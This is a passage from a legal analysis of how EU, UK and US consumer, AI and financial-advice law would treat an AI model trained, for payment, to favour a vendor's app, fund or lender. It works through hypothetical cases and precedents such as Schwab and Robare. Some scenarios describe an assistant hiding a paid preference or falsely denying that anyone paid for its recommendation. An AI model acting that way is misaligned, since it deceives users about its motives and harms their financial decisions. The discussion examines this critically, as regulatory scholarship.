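| Article 7(4a) | Missing information about what determines a ranking | Yes |

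A developer can't defend a blacklisted practice by arguing that hiding the payment changed nothing. A regulator relying on the blacklist therefore wouldn't have to overcome the most awkward evidence about paid preferences, the finding in the book experiment that a label and a warning made no significant difference.

The developer would reply that courts should read the list narrowly, because the practices on it are the only ones that count as unfair under the directive without a case-by-case assessment. Only the legislature can change the list, so a court can't add an item to cover an assistant's answer that doesn't fit the existing wording.

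### Is the assistant's answer a paid search result?

*Directive (EU) 2019/2161* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) added point 11a, the closest match for case A, in which the vendor paid for the training. Point 11a requires a business that returns results for a consumer's "online search query" to clearly disclose any ads among them and any payment made "specifically for achieving higher ranking".

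Regulators were already asking for similar information before the new item took effect. According to EU Reporter's *Commission urges Google to be more transparent in their search engine results* (2021), the European Commission and national consumer authorities told Google that people need to know how it ranks results and whether payments may influence the ranking.

A question typed into a chat is probably a search query. Point 11a doesn't define the term, but Article 7(4a) describes a query as "a keyword, phrase or other input", and "Which budgeting app should I use?" is a phrase. The service doesn't have to be a search engine. In its introductory notes, the directive *Better enforcement and modernisation of Union consumer protection rules* (2019) lists marketplaces, search engines and comparison websites as examples of businesses that offer online search.

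It is harder to call the answer a search result, especially if the assistant does not look up web pages before it replies. An assistant that answers from its weights alone, as one did in Parikh's spot check, has not searched in the ordinary sense. The developer could argue that a search result is an item found in an index, whereas its model composes a new text.

The rule's purpose supports a broader reading. The legislators wrote that higher ranking or prominent placement in search results "has an important impact on consumers", and a recommendation the assistant makes from its weights, without searching, can have the same impact. The user often can't tell whether the assistant searched. It would also be odd if a developer could escape the ban by switching off web search for the questions on which it had sold a preference. Still, a court might decide that the legislators meant the rule to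 cover only lists of links and offers.

The directive defines ranking as "the relative prominence given to products", whatever technology the business uses to present them. So it doesn't matter whether the preference is in an auction, a system prompt or the model's weights. An answer that names app X and leaves out Y and Z gives X as much prominence as an answer can, so the developer would have a weak argument that it isn't a ranking.

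The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which regulates the largest platforms, has a similar definition of ranking but adds the words "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". A developer could argue that the legislature would have put similar words in the UCPD if it had meant to cover single answers. A regulator could argue that the later law only spelled out what "relative prominence" already meant. The regulator's argument seems better, since a product that the assistant leaves out is plainly less prominent than the one it names. This question doesn't arise if the assistant lists three apps with X at the top.

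### Is a training fee payment "specifically" for rank?

In case A, the vendor pays the developer specifically to make the model favor X. Point 11a concerns the payment's purpose, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the payment changed a particular answer. The developer would have hidden the payment even from users who would have been recommended X without it.

In case B, the vendor funds or supplies training data and the developer promises nothing about rank. The legislators excluded payments for general services, such as listing fees and membership subscriptions, as long as the payments "are not dedicated to achieving higher ranking". But they included indirect payment, such as when a seller accepts a higher commission on each sale or takes on some other obligation that has a higher ranking as its specific effect.

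A vendor that supplies its manuals so that the assistant can explain X's features is like a marketplace member who pays a subscription. A vendor that supplies thousands of budgeting answers that all recommend X is doing something much more specific, even if the contract calls it a "data partnership". The uncertain case is a vendor whose general-purpose data happen to raise X's share of recommendations. That distortion might require disclosure under the FTC's paid-inclusion guidance, but probably not under point 11a, where the word "specifically" requires a closer link between the payment and the rank.

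Point 11a is easier to comply with than a rule that requires a label on each ad. The provider has to tell consumers, in a "concise, easily accessible and intelligible form", that a seller paid for a higher ranking, but doesn't have to identify which words resulted from the payment. A line under every answer about budgeting apps, saying that the vendor of X paid to be recommended more often, could be enough. The developer could then keep selling the preference without breaching point 11a. The FTC is stricter about the headphone site, whose paid rankings it considers deceptive even with disclosure.

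### A fashion magazine and the meaning of payment

Point 11 is older and covers advertorials, which are paid promotions that look like editorial content. The leading case is *Peek & Cloppenburg* (C-371/20), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2021. In that case, the magazine *Grazia* invited readers to a night of private shopping at a German fashion store. The store paid no money for the article, but it let the magazine use copyrighted pictures of the goods for free (Luzak and Goanta, 2022, *#Paidpartnership Means More than Money*).

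The Court held that the pictures could count as payment. It reasoned that a ban limited to money would do little to protect people from hidden advertising or preserve their confidence in a neutral press. Any benefit with an asset value can count as payment, as long as a causal link connects it to the publication.

Like the vendor's data in case B, the pictures were both the payment and part of the promotion. A developer that needs good bookkeeping examples saves money if a vendor supplies them, so the data have an asset value. The developer could still dispute the causal link. Luzak and Goanta describe the same difficulty with gifts to influencers. A brand has made a bargain if it sends a product on the understanding that the influencer will advertise it, but perhaps not if the product is only a gift. They also note that the European Commission's guidance counts even unsolicited gifts as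 consideration, so a developer can't safely assume that free data don't count as payment.

Point 11 has two other requirements that fit an assistant less well. It covers "editorial content in the media", which Luzak and Goanta interpret as mass communication that mixes facts with the author's opinion and has an editor responsible for it. An answer that lists X's features and then recommends it does mix fact and opinion. But Luzak and Goanta defend applying the rule to social media partly because the public, or at least a large following, can read the posts, whereas an assistant writes its answer for one person. A regulator could point out that the same model gives similar advice to millions of people, but relying on point 11a would be easier.

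The Court has also been reluctant to apply the UCPD to publishers. In *RLvS* (2013), a German newspaper publisher had printed sponsored articles without the label that local press law required. The Court held that the directive didn't apply to the publisher, because the articles promoted the sponsors' products and were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the newspaper. A developer could make the same argument about its assistant's answers and say that any complaint should go to the vendor.

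That defense has two weaknesses. The UCPD's definition of a trader includes "anyone acting in the name of or on behalf of a trader", which fits a developer under contract to promote X. People may also choose an assistant because its advice seems impartial, and they are less likely to choose a free advertising paper for that reason. The defense is very weak against point 11a, because the legislators expected the provider of the search function to make the disclosure.

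### Hidden commercial intent

If a court decides that an assistant's answer is neither a search result nor editorial content, Article 7(2) could still apply. It covers any trader who "fails to identify the commercial intent of the commercial practice", unless that intent is already apparent from the context. The regulator must also show that this failure is likely to cause the average consumer to make a different decision.

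Article 7(2) fits a trained-in preference because it doesn't depend on the form of the promotion. "For a household budget I would choose X" reads as advice, and nothing around it reveals that the developer is paid for the recommendation. The UCPD makes some allowance for media with little space or time, such as a short radio spot, but an assistant that can write several paragraphs about budgeting apps has room for a sentence disclosing who paid.

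The developer's best defense is to argue that the average consumer, whom the directive describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", knows AI companies need revenue and takes their product advice with some suspicion. The directive adds that the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test". A judge can consider a survey but has to decide how a typical consumer would react. This means a regulator could win without a survey, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict than under the FTC's approach, where deceiving a significant minority is enough.

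The book experiment gives a regulator moderate support for arguing that hiding the intent affects consumers' decisions. About one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up once they learned which books were sponsored. The directive requires only a likely effect on the average consumer, but a developer would argue that the average consumer is more like the six in seven who still kept theirs.

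The vendor might also rely on an introductory note to the UCPD that accepts "legitimate product placement", but the same sentence limits this to practices that don't impair people's ability to make an informed decision. A family that asked for advice and got an answer the vendor had paid for has a good argument that its ability was impaired.

A false denial is a simpler case, because Article 6 prohibits deceiving consumers about "the motives for the commercial practice", about sponsorship, and about a trader's affiliations. If the shopkeeper asks whether anybody paid for the recommendation and the assistant says no, the developer has given false information on these subjects. A developer that published a promise that nobody can buy influence over the answers, and then sold some, would face the same problem.

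Point 22 of the blacklist, which covers businesses that create the impression that they aren't acting for business purposes, doesn't fit an undisclosed paid preference well. Most people know that a company runs the assistant, and taking money from one more source doesn't change that. The item would fit better if the assistant claimed to have no commercial purpose, or posed as another customer and wrote that its own family had used X for years.

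In case C, the developer itself sells X. Points 11 and 11a probably don't apply, because no other business has paid the developer. Article 7(2) doesn't require a payment, so it could apply if the assistant and the app have different brands and the developer hides the connection. The Digital Markets Act forbids designated "gatekeepers", the largest platform companies, from favoring their own products when they rank results on the services the Act covers.

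The UCPD is of little use in case D, where the assistant came to favor X through ordinary training. Nobody paid for the preference, and the developer has no commercial intent regarding X to disclose.

In case E, a bank licensed a model without knowing that it favored a vendor. If the bank offers the assistant only to small businesses, the UCPD doesn't protect the users. If the bank also offers it to families, the directive applies to the bank as it does to any other trader, whereas the FTC has no power over banks under Section 5. A court can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intent or negligence. Financial products also come under stricter EU rules on payments to advisers.

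### The duty to explain a ranking

Article 7(4a) covers traders that let consumers search for products from different sellers. These traders must explain the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance. The explanation must be in a section that people can easily reach from the results.

The legal definition of parameters is broad and includes "specific signals incorporated into algorithms or other adjustment or demotion mechanisms". A reward bonus for answers that name X is an adjustment of this kind. A developer would then have to mention the bonus and indicate roughly how much it counts relative to price or quality. The developer may not know this, because a language model has no list of criteria with numerical weights. But the duty requires only a general description, not disclosure of the algorithms or a separate explanation for each question.

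Article 7(4a) exempts online search engines because a 2019 EU regulation already requires them to publish similar information, including how payment can affect a ranking. The Commission proposed repealing that regulation in November 2025. The regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". That definition could cover an assistant that searches the web. An assistant that answers from its weights doesn't search websites, so the exemption probably doesn't apply to it, but its developer could argue that Article 7(4a) doesn't cover it at all. Point 11a has no exemption for search engines.

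### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents as a response to unfair commercial practices online. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the act would repeal the UCPD and regulate commercial practices toward consumers offline as well as online. They think "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be a more accurate title.

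A regulation applies directly in every member state, so one text would replace 27 national versions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal re-enacts the substance of the UCPD and adds nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. The existing disputes over search results, editorial content and commercial intent would therefore largely remain, as would the limit to consumers, which leaves the shopkeeper's question about accounting software outside the law.

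Article 10 is the most useful addition for dealing with a paid preference. It bans designing, organizing or operating online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and any breach would automatically count as unfair. EU consumer law already uses "online interface" for software in general, including websites and applications, so a chat assistant should qualify. A regulator could then argue that a developer that hides a deal to recommend X is operating its assistant deceptively, without having to prove that the assistant's answer is a search result.

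The developer would answer that Article 10 concerns deceptive design, such as a hard-to-find cancel button. A trained-in preference changes what the assistant writes without changing the buttons or menus. The word "operating" is broad enough to include the answers, but this is arguable, and a sentence in the final text could settle it.

The Commission would also gain the power to add deceptive designs to a new part of the blacklist without going back to the legislature. It could perhaps use that power to ban undisclosed training deals. Sibony and colleagues welcome the idea but want the power to cover the whole blacklist, so that the law doesn't depend on whether a practice is digital.

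Another change in the proposal would weaken the *RLvS* defense by making clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of consumer decision the law protects. A regulator could argue that people keep using an assistant because they think its advice is impartial, and that hiding the sale of that advice distorts this decision even if they never buy X.

The proposal would also broaden the protection of vulnerable consumers by considering a person's circumstances as well as traits such as age. Those circumstances could include serious financial distress, like that of the user in the payday-loan test.

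The proposal's new rules for influencers require the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" in each communication. It defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products in exchange for payment. Read literally, that definition could cover the developer of a popular assistant, but the drafters almost certainly had people in mind. If a court applied the rule to the developer, the developer would have to put one of those labels on each promotional answer and would again have to work out which answers were promotional.

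Before the proposal came out, Punto Informatico said in the headline of *Digital Fairness Act* that there would be bans for AI chatbots. The proposal's articles on deceptive design, influencers, personalized advertising and personalized prices don't single out AI assistants. Sibony and colleagues think the protection of consumers who use AI agents still needs careful study.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions. The law would apply only 12 months after it entered into force, and a family that gets a paid recommendation before then has to rely on the UCPD.

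### Do the Digital Services Act's ad labels apply?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 has the EU's most detailed rules on labeling online ads. Article 26 requires online platforms to label each ad as an ad and to tell the user on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, and the main reasons they are seeing it. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that decides which information to suggest or put first.

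These rules would suit the family's question well, but both apply only to online platforms. The DSA defines a platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and spreads it to the public at their request, as a social network or marketplace does. An assistant generates an answer and shows it to one person. A feature that lets users publish chats or share custom assistants might be a platform, but an ordinary private chat probably isn't.

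The DSA's definition of an advertisement is also a problem, because it covers information that a platform presents in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information". In case A, the vendor supplies no particular message and pays only to make a recommendation more likely.

An assistant that searches the web could count as an online search engine under the DSA. The heavier duties apply once a service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023, so Google's AI Overviews appear within a designated service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold.

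A designated search engine must assess the serious risks of its service, including risks to consumer protection, and keep a public archive of the ads it presents. An honest risk assessment should mention that the developer sells the model's recommendations. But designation doesn't turn a search engine into a platform, so Articles 26 and 27 wouldn't apply in full. The DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces is also limited to platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would apply a similar ban to every trader with an online interface.

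### The AI Act and manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly according to the risks they pose. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says that consumer tools such as chatbots usually face minimal obligations under the Act.

One of the EU AI Act's few outright bans could apply to a paid preference. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

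Unlike the UCPD, Article 5 protects any person, so it could help the shopkeeper who asked about accounting software. A developer that trains a model to recommend X and conceals the payment is arguably using a deceptive technique on purpose. But Article 5 also requires significant harm, and losing some money and being annoyed by a slightly worse accounting program is unlikely to be enough. A hidden preference for a payday lender, shown to someone who can't pay the rent, would make a much stronger case. The Act's introductory notes count serious damage to a person's financial interests as harm, but they also exclude common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws. So a regulator would probably have to show first that the deal violated a law such as the UCPD.

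The AI Act's transparency duties mostly concern whether a system or its output is artificial. Developers must design assistants so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark generated text and images in a way that software can detect. A developer could meet both requirements without disclosing who paid for a recommendation.

The rules for general-purpose models, which most assistants run on, are more relevant. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give companies that build on their models documentation that includes the type and provenance of the training data. In case E, the bank could check that documentation for signs that a vendor had supplied data. But the public summary is too general to reveal thousands of sponsored examples among billions of documents. A developer could also create the preference through a reward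 bonus for naming X, which isn't training content and would add nothing to the summary.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had put the UCPD into British law. It bans paid editorial promotion that isn't clearly identified, and it treats failing to reveal commercial intent as a misleading omission if the failure is likely to change a consumer's decision. The UK left the EU before point 11a took effect and never had to copy it, so a British case about a paid preference would probably rest on hidden commercial intent. The Act defines a consumer as someone acting "wholly or mainly" outside their business, so a shopkeeper who wanted one program mostly for the family's budget and occasionally for the shop would qualify. For software meant only for the shop, separate regulations from 2008 protect businesses against misleading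 advertising.

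## Do the duties of financial advisers and brokers go further?

Suppose the shopkeeper asks the same assistant which investment fund to put savings into. The assistant recommends fund X, whose manager paid the developer to train the model to favor it. The training is the same as in case A, but people who give investment advice for a living often owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest with loyalty and care.

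An adviser that hides a payment breaches its fiduciary duty even if it never claimed to be impartial, because the duty comes with the relationship. The FTC's deception test depends instead on what the shopkeeper is likely to believe about the recommendation, so a regulator has to prove something different. It is harder to decide whether the developer of a general-purpose assistant is an adviser at all.

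### Who counts as an investment adviser?

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about securities such as stocks, bonds and fund shares. The advice can be direct or "through publications or writings". Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, said in 1987 that the compensation doesn't have to come from the person who gets the advice. A developer could therefore be an adviser even to people who use its assistant for free. The staff also thought that a person who gives specific advice more than rarely is in the business of advising.

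A developer would argue that it sells a general tool and that advice about funds is a tiny part of the tool's output. It might also rely on the Act's exclusion for the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after he was convicted of crimes that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept selling newsletters that recommended specific stocks, and the SEC sued to stop him. Five justices held that the newsletters fell within the exclusion. They reasoned that Congress wanted to regulate people who give personal advice and leave the press alone, and Lowe's newsletters gave every subscriber the same recommendations, regardless of portfolio or needs.

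An assistant's answer fits this exclusion poorly. If the shopkeeper mentions being 52, having $40,000 in savings and hoping to retire at 65, the assistant will probably use those facts, and nobody else will get quite the same reply. A chat resembles the telephone hotline Lowe advertised more than his newsletter. The trial judge barred Lowe from giving subscribers information by phone, by individual letter or in person, and Lowe did not contest the ban on personalized advice by hotline. If the shopkeeper asks only "Which fund should I buy?", the reply might be closer to a newsletter's, unless the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

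The payment is another obstacle for the developer. The Court presumed that a bona fide publication contains "disinterested commentary and analysis", unlike the promotional material that a "tout" sends out. Nobody suggested that Lowe had a stake in the stocks, whereas the developer in case A sells its recommendations.

Justice Byron White, who agreed only with the result, thought this part of the reasoning was unworkable. To find out whether a publisher was disinterested, the SEC would need to see the publisher's holdings, but it could demand them only from someone it already knew to be an adviser. A developer with a secret contract would benefit from the same circularity, because it would look disinterested until the contract became known.

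A developer whose assistant tailors its fund recommendations to users' finances probably can't use the publisher's exclusion. It is less certain that the developer is in the advice business at all, and the courts do not appear to have settled this. A registered advisory firm that offers the assistant to its own clients is a much clearer case, because the firm owes them the duty whatever software it uses.

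### Anyone paid to praise a security

Even a developer that isn't an adviser can't secretly take a fund's money to promote the fund. Under Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who publicizes a security in return for something of value, directly or indirectly, from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer must disclose the payment and its amount. The law covers letters and other communications as well as advertisements, so a private chat probably counts.

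In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle SEC charges over an Instagram post that promoted a crypto token. The post carried the tag "#ad" but didn't mention her $250,000 fee. By that standard, a "sponsored" label alone on the assistant's answer wouldn't be enough. For a fund recommendation, a violation of this old rule against touting may well be the simplest charge to bring in case A, since the SEC wouldn't have to decide whether the developer is an adviser, a publisher or something else. However, the rule requires only disclosure, and the fund doesn't have to suit the shopkeeper.

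### What an adviser owes its clients

The leading case on advisers' conflicts is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). A registered adviser bought shares for itself, recommended them to clients as a long-term investment, and sold its own shares once the recommendation had pushed up the price. The Court held that the SEC could get an order making the adviser disclose this practice to its clients. The SEC didn't have to prove that any client had lost money.

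The Court read the Advisers Act as an attempt to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict of interest that might incline an adviser "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that isn't disinterested. The word "unconsciously" helps apply this reading to a preference in a model's weights. The firm that took the money has a conflict even if the employee who passes on the model's recommendation believes in it and knows nothing about the payment.

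In its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), the SEC divided the fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Care means giving advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. Loyalty means the adviser can't put its own interest ahead of the client's. The adviser must eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

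Disclosure must be more specific than telling clients that the firm has "conflicts", and an ordinary saver may need a fuller explanation than a pension fund would. The SEC says that if a client consents to a conflict, the conflict itself doesn't breach the adviser's duty, but the adviser must still act in the client's best interest. Suppose an advisory firm told the shopkeeper exactly what fund X's manager had paid, and the shopkeeper agreed to go ahead. The firm could still be liable for recommending X if X were a bad choice for someone retiring in 13 years.

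The duty of care also covers situations that the rules on hidden payment miss, such as case D, where nobody paid. An advisory firm that used the model in that case would have no payment to disclose, but it would still need a reason to think that X suited the client. The fact that many websites mention X doesn't show that it does.

### Why "we may be paid" is not enough

A developer or adviser might hope to disclose the payment in one vague sentence, such as "We may receive compensation from companies whose products we recommend." The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a case about a Houston advisory firm's similar disclosure in *The Robare Group, Ltd., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019).

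In 2004 the Robare Group agreed to a revenue-sharing deal with Fidelity, the company that held its clients' investments. Fidelity paid Robare between $2 and $12 for every $10,000 that clients invested in certain funds on its platform. Robare received about $400,000 over eight years, or 2.5% of its revenue. Its principals admitted that the deal gave them a reason to prefer those funds, but denied ever acting on it.

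For years, Robare told clients in the form describing its business that some of its staff "may receive selling compensation" and that such arrangements "may create a conflict of interest". The form didn't mention the deal with Fidelity. In late 2011, Fidelity's compliance team looked for the deal in the form and couldn't find it. Robare added a description after Fidelity threatened to stop paying. But Robare didn't explain that only some of the funds in the category it described generated payments, so clients still couldn't tell which recommendations earned it money. Robare did not disclose the payment formula until April 2014.

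An administrative judge dismissed the case, but the SEC's commissioners reversed the dismissal. Proskauer's *DC Circuit Opinion Reaffirms Fiduciary and Disclosure Obligations of Advisers* quotes their explanation that the "may" wording "in no way revealed" that Robare actually had an arrangement. The appeals court upheld the finding that Robare had been negligent, which is enough for a violation without intent to deceive. It overturned a separate finding that Robare had willfully misled the SEC, because negligent conduct can't also be willful, and told the commissioners to reconsider the penalties.

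Lawyers disagreed about how much the court had decided. Ropes & Gray's *Robare v. SEC* (2019) suggested that "may" might or might not be sufficient in other cases. Five weeks after the ruling, the SEC said in its 2019 interpretation that an adviser can use "may" for a conflict that doesn't exist yet but could reasonably arise, and that "may" without further explanation is inadequate once the conflict exists.

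A developer that had signed the contract in case A would fall on the wrong side of that line. So would one that said "some fund companies pay us" without naming them, since Robare's 2011 description failed for much the same reason. The SEC also didn't have to show that Fidelity's money had changed any recommendation, so an adviser's conflict is much easier to establish than the effect of the training.

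### What brokers owe their customers

Many people buy funds through a broker, a firm that carries out trades for customers. Since 2020, brokers have had to follow a federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, when they recommend securities to ordinary savers. The rule, published in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, forbids brokers to put their own interest ahead of the customer's, and they comply by meeting four obligations.

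| Obligation | What the broker must do | What that means for a model trained to favor fund X |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Give the customer all material facts about the relationship and its conflicts in writing, before or when it makes the recommendation | The customer must learn of the payment no later than the answer that names X |
| Care | Have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest | The broker needs a better reason than that the model chose X |
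| Conflict of interest | Adopt and enforce written policies to identify conflicts and then disclose, mitigate or eliminate them | The broker must look for payments that influence the model |
| Compliance | Adopt and enforce written policies to follow the rest of the rule | The broker has to supervise what the model recommends |

Under the conflict obligation, a broker can usually deal with a conflict by disclosing it. But it must mitigate any conflict that gives an individual employee a reason to put the employee's or the firm's interest ahead of the customer's, for example by changing how it pays its staff. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards based on sales of specific securities within a limited period. If it recommends only certain securities, such as its own funds, it must also prevent that restriction from leading to recommendations that favor the firm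 over the customer.

These stricter requirements are written for human salespeople. The duty to mitigate applies to incentives for "a natural person", and a language model isn't one. When the SEC banned bonuses, it probably did not have in mind the reward bonus a model gets in training, which is only a number in a calculation. A broker could therefore argue that it has to disclose a payment for training but needn't reduce the payment's influence. That would be an odd result, since the trained model may push X more consistently than a salesperson hoping for a bonus.

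The care obligation closes most of this gap. If training had raised X's share of recommendations from 20% to 69%, as in the toy example, the broker would need a reasonable basis to believe that X was in the best interest of every customer advised to buy it, given the customer's age, finances and risk tolerance.

The care requirement also matters if a brokerage, like the bank in case E, licenses a model without knowing that it favors X. The rule defines a conflict as an interest that might incline the broker toward a recommendation, and a brokerage that received nothing has no such interest in X. But the brokerage must still use "reasonable diligence, care, and skill" to understand what it recommends, and it would have trouble showing that it did so if it never tested the model's choices.

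The developer of a general assistant would usually be outside these rules because it doesn't carry out trades. It would be more likely to be covered if the fund paid it a commission on each purchase, since the SEC treats payment tied to transactions as a strong sign that a company is acting as a broker. Regulation Best Interest also protects only people who use a recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. If the shopkeeper were investing the shop's spare cash, the regulation wouldn't apply, although an adviser's fiduciary duty would.

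### Schwab's robo-adviser

The nearest precedent for a conflict of interest built into software involves Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a "robo-adviser" that the brokerage Charles Schwab launched in 2015. A robo-adviser asks clients about their goals and attitude to risk, then picks a mix of investments and rebalances it automatically. Schwab charged no advisory fee, but each portfolio held part of the client's money in cash.

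Schwab moved that cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the lower interest it paid to clients. Schwab therefore earned more when the software allocated more to cash. For example, if a $50,000 portfolio held 10% in cash and the bank earned three percentage points more than it paid, Schwab would make $150 a year from a client who paid no fee.

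According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients in disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service would seek "optimal" returns. It also advertised the service as having no hidden fees. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's director of enforcement, said the real basis for the allocation was "how much money the company wanted to make".

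Three Schwab subsidiaries settled in June 2022 for $186,536,861, according to NYU Law. That total included a $135 million civil penalty, about $46 million in profits that Schwab had to give up, and $5.6 million in interest. The subsidiaries also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and advertised the service. The SEC's administrative summary (2022) shows that two of the three violated the provision at issue in *Robare*, for which negligence is enough.

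Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures*, the company defended cash as a "key component of any sound investment strategy" and said it had never hidden that it earned revenue from its services. It described a trade in which investors avoid a fee and let Schwab hold some of their money in cash. That fairly describes a legitimate product, but the SEC's complaint was that Schwab had not told clients the terms. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action alleging that Schwab breached its fiduciary duty through the same product, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

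The Schwab case resembles a paid preference in an AI assistant. Schwab's portfolios contained no advertisement or separate sponsored part that clients could have removed. The software built the company's interest into every portfolio, which looked like the result of a calculation on the client's behalf. The SEC could still describe what was wrong by comparing what Schwab told its clients with how Schwab had set the allocation.

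Schwab favored its own affiliate, as the developer in case C favors its own product, but there are also important differences. Schwab's clients could see how much cash they held, even if they didn't know the reason, while a shopkeeper who hears only about X can't see that the training pushed Y down. Schwab's own analysis had shown the cost to clients, whereas a developer may never run the comparison. And Schwab's subsidiaries were registered advisers, so they clearly owed a duty.

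### The rule that the SEC proposed and dropped

A year after the settlement, the SEC proposed a general rule for conflicts of interest in software. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), covered technologies that advisers and brokers use to predict or guide investors' behavior, and mentioned large language models among the tools firms had adopted. The SEC worried that such a tool might put the firm's interest first "intentionally or unintentionally", and could harm far more people than one biased employee. The proposal's examples of conflicts included revenue-sharing payments from the companies behind investment products, which is probably the form case A would take in this industry.

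The proposal would have gone further than the existing duties. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC Proposes Rule Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023), firms would have had to eliminate or neutralize the effect of certain conflicts and keep written policies and records. An adviser that took money to train its model to favor fund X couldn't have complied just by notifying clients. It would have had to retrain the model or cancel the preference some other way.

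The SEC also considered a narrower version that would have exempted technologies that draw on large datasets if the firm had no reason to believe that the data favored its interests. This exemption would have roughly separated case D from a knowing version of case B. A firm using a model trained on ordinary web text could have claimed it, but a firm that had accepted thousands of examples from fund X's manager could not have.

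In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, industry groups called the rule "unnecessary, inadequately reasoned, and fatally flawed" and asked the SEC to withdraw it. The SEC, under new leadership, withdrew it and 13 other proposals in June 2025. According to the withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), any future action would require a new proposal. The older duties still apply to software, as the Schwab case showed, but they let firms address most conflicts through disclosure.

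### Mortgages, loans and credit cards

Most loans and credit cards aren't securities, so the SEC's rules for advisers don't cover them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has authority over many companies that offer them, and it published two pieces of guidance on comparison websites that came very close to case A.

In February 2023 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion on mortgage comparison websites. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 prohibits payments for referring borrowers to mortgage lenders and related businesses. The CFPB reasoned that a comparison site makes a referral when it steers borrowers or influences their choice by presenting lenders in a way that isn't neutral. If a lender pays even partly for that treatment, the site has taken an illegal fee.

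That reasoning doesn't depend on a list, a label or a separate ad. An assistant trained to favor one mortgage lender doesn't present lenders neutrally, and the lender in case A pays for that favoritism. Disclosure generally wouldn't solve the problem, because the law prohibits the fee itself. The law does allow some referrals between affiliated companies if the borrower learns of the connection, which could help a developer in case C.

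The CFPB went beyond mortgages in a February 2024 circular. Federal law bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance, including taking unreasonable advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on a company to act in that person's interests. The CFPB thought people can reasonably rely on a comparison tool in this way. An operator that steers them toward a credit card or loan because it earns more from that product may therefore break the law. This is close to a duty of loyalty, and a company could owe it without ever having registered as an adviser.

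The CFPB withdrew both documents in May 2025, in a notice that revoked 67 pieces of guidance. The laws they interpreted remain in force, so a regulator or a court could still adopt the same reading. But a developer that took payment today to make its assistant favor a lender would no longer be ignoring the agency's published position.

### The EU's limits on inducements

In the European Union, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) has governed investment advice since 2018. It defines advice as a personal recommendation, one that a firm presents as suitable for a particular client or bases on that client's circumstances. A recommendation issued only to the public doesn't count. This distinction is similar to the one in *Lowe*. An answer that takes account of the shopkeeper's age and savings would probably be personal. A company that gives such advice professionally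 normally needs a license, which the developer of a general assistant may not have. The first dispute in case A could therefore be about unlicensed advice instead of hidden payment.

MiFID II calls payments from outsiders "inducements", and the limits depend on how the firm describes itself. A firm that says its advice is independent can't keep money from fund companies and can accept only minor benefits, such as general product information. The same ban applies to firms that manage clients' portfolios. Thousands of training examples recommending X would hardly be a minor benefit, so the ban should cover most versions of case B as well as case A.

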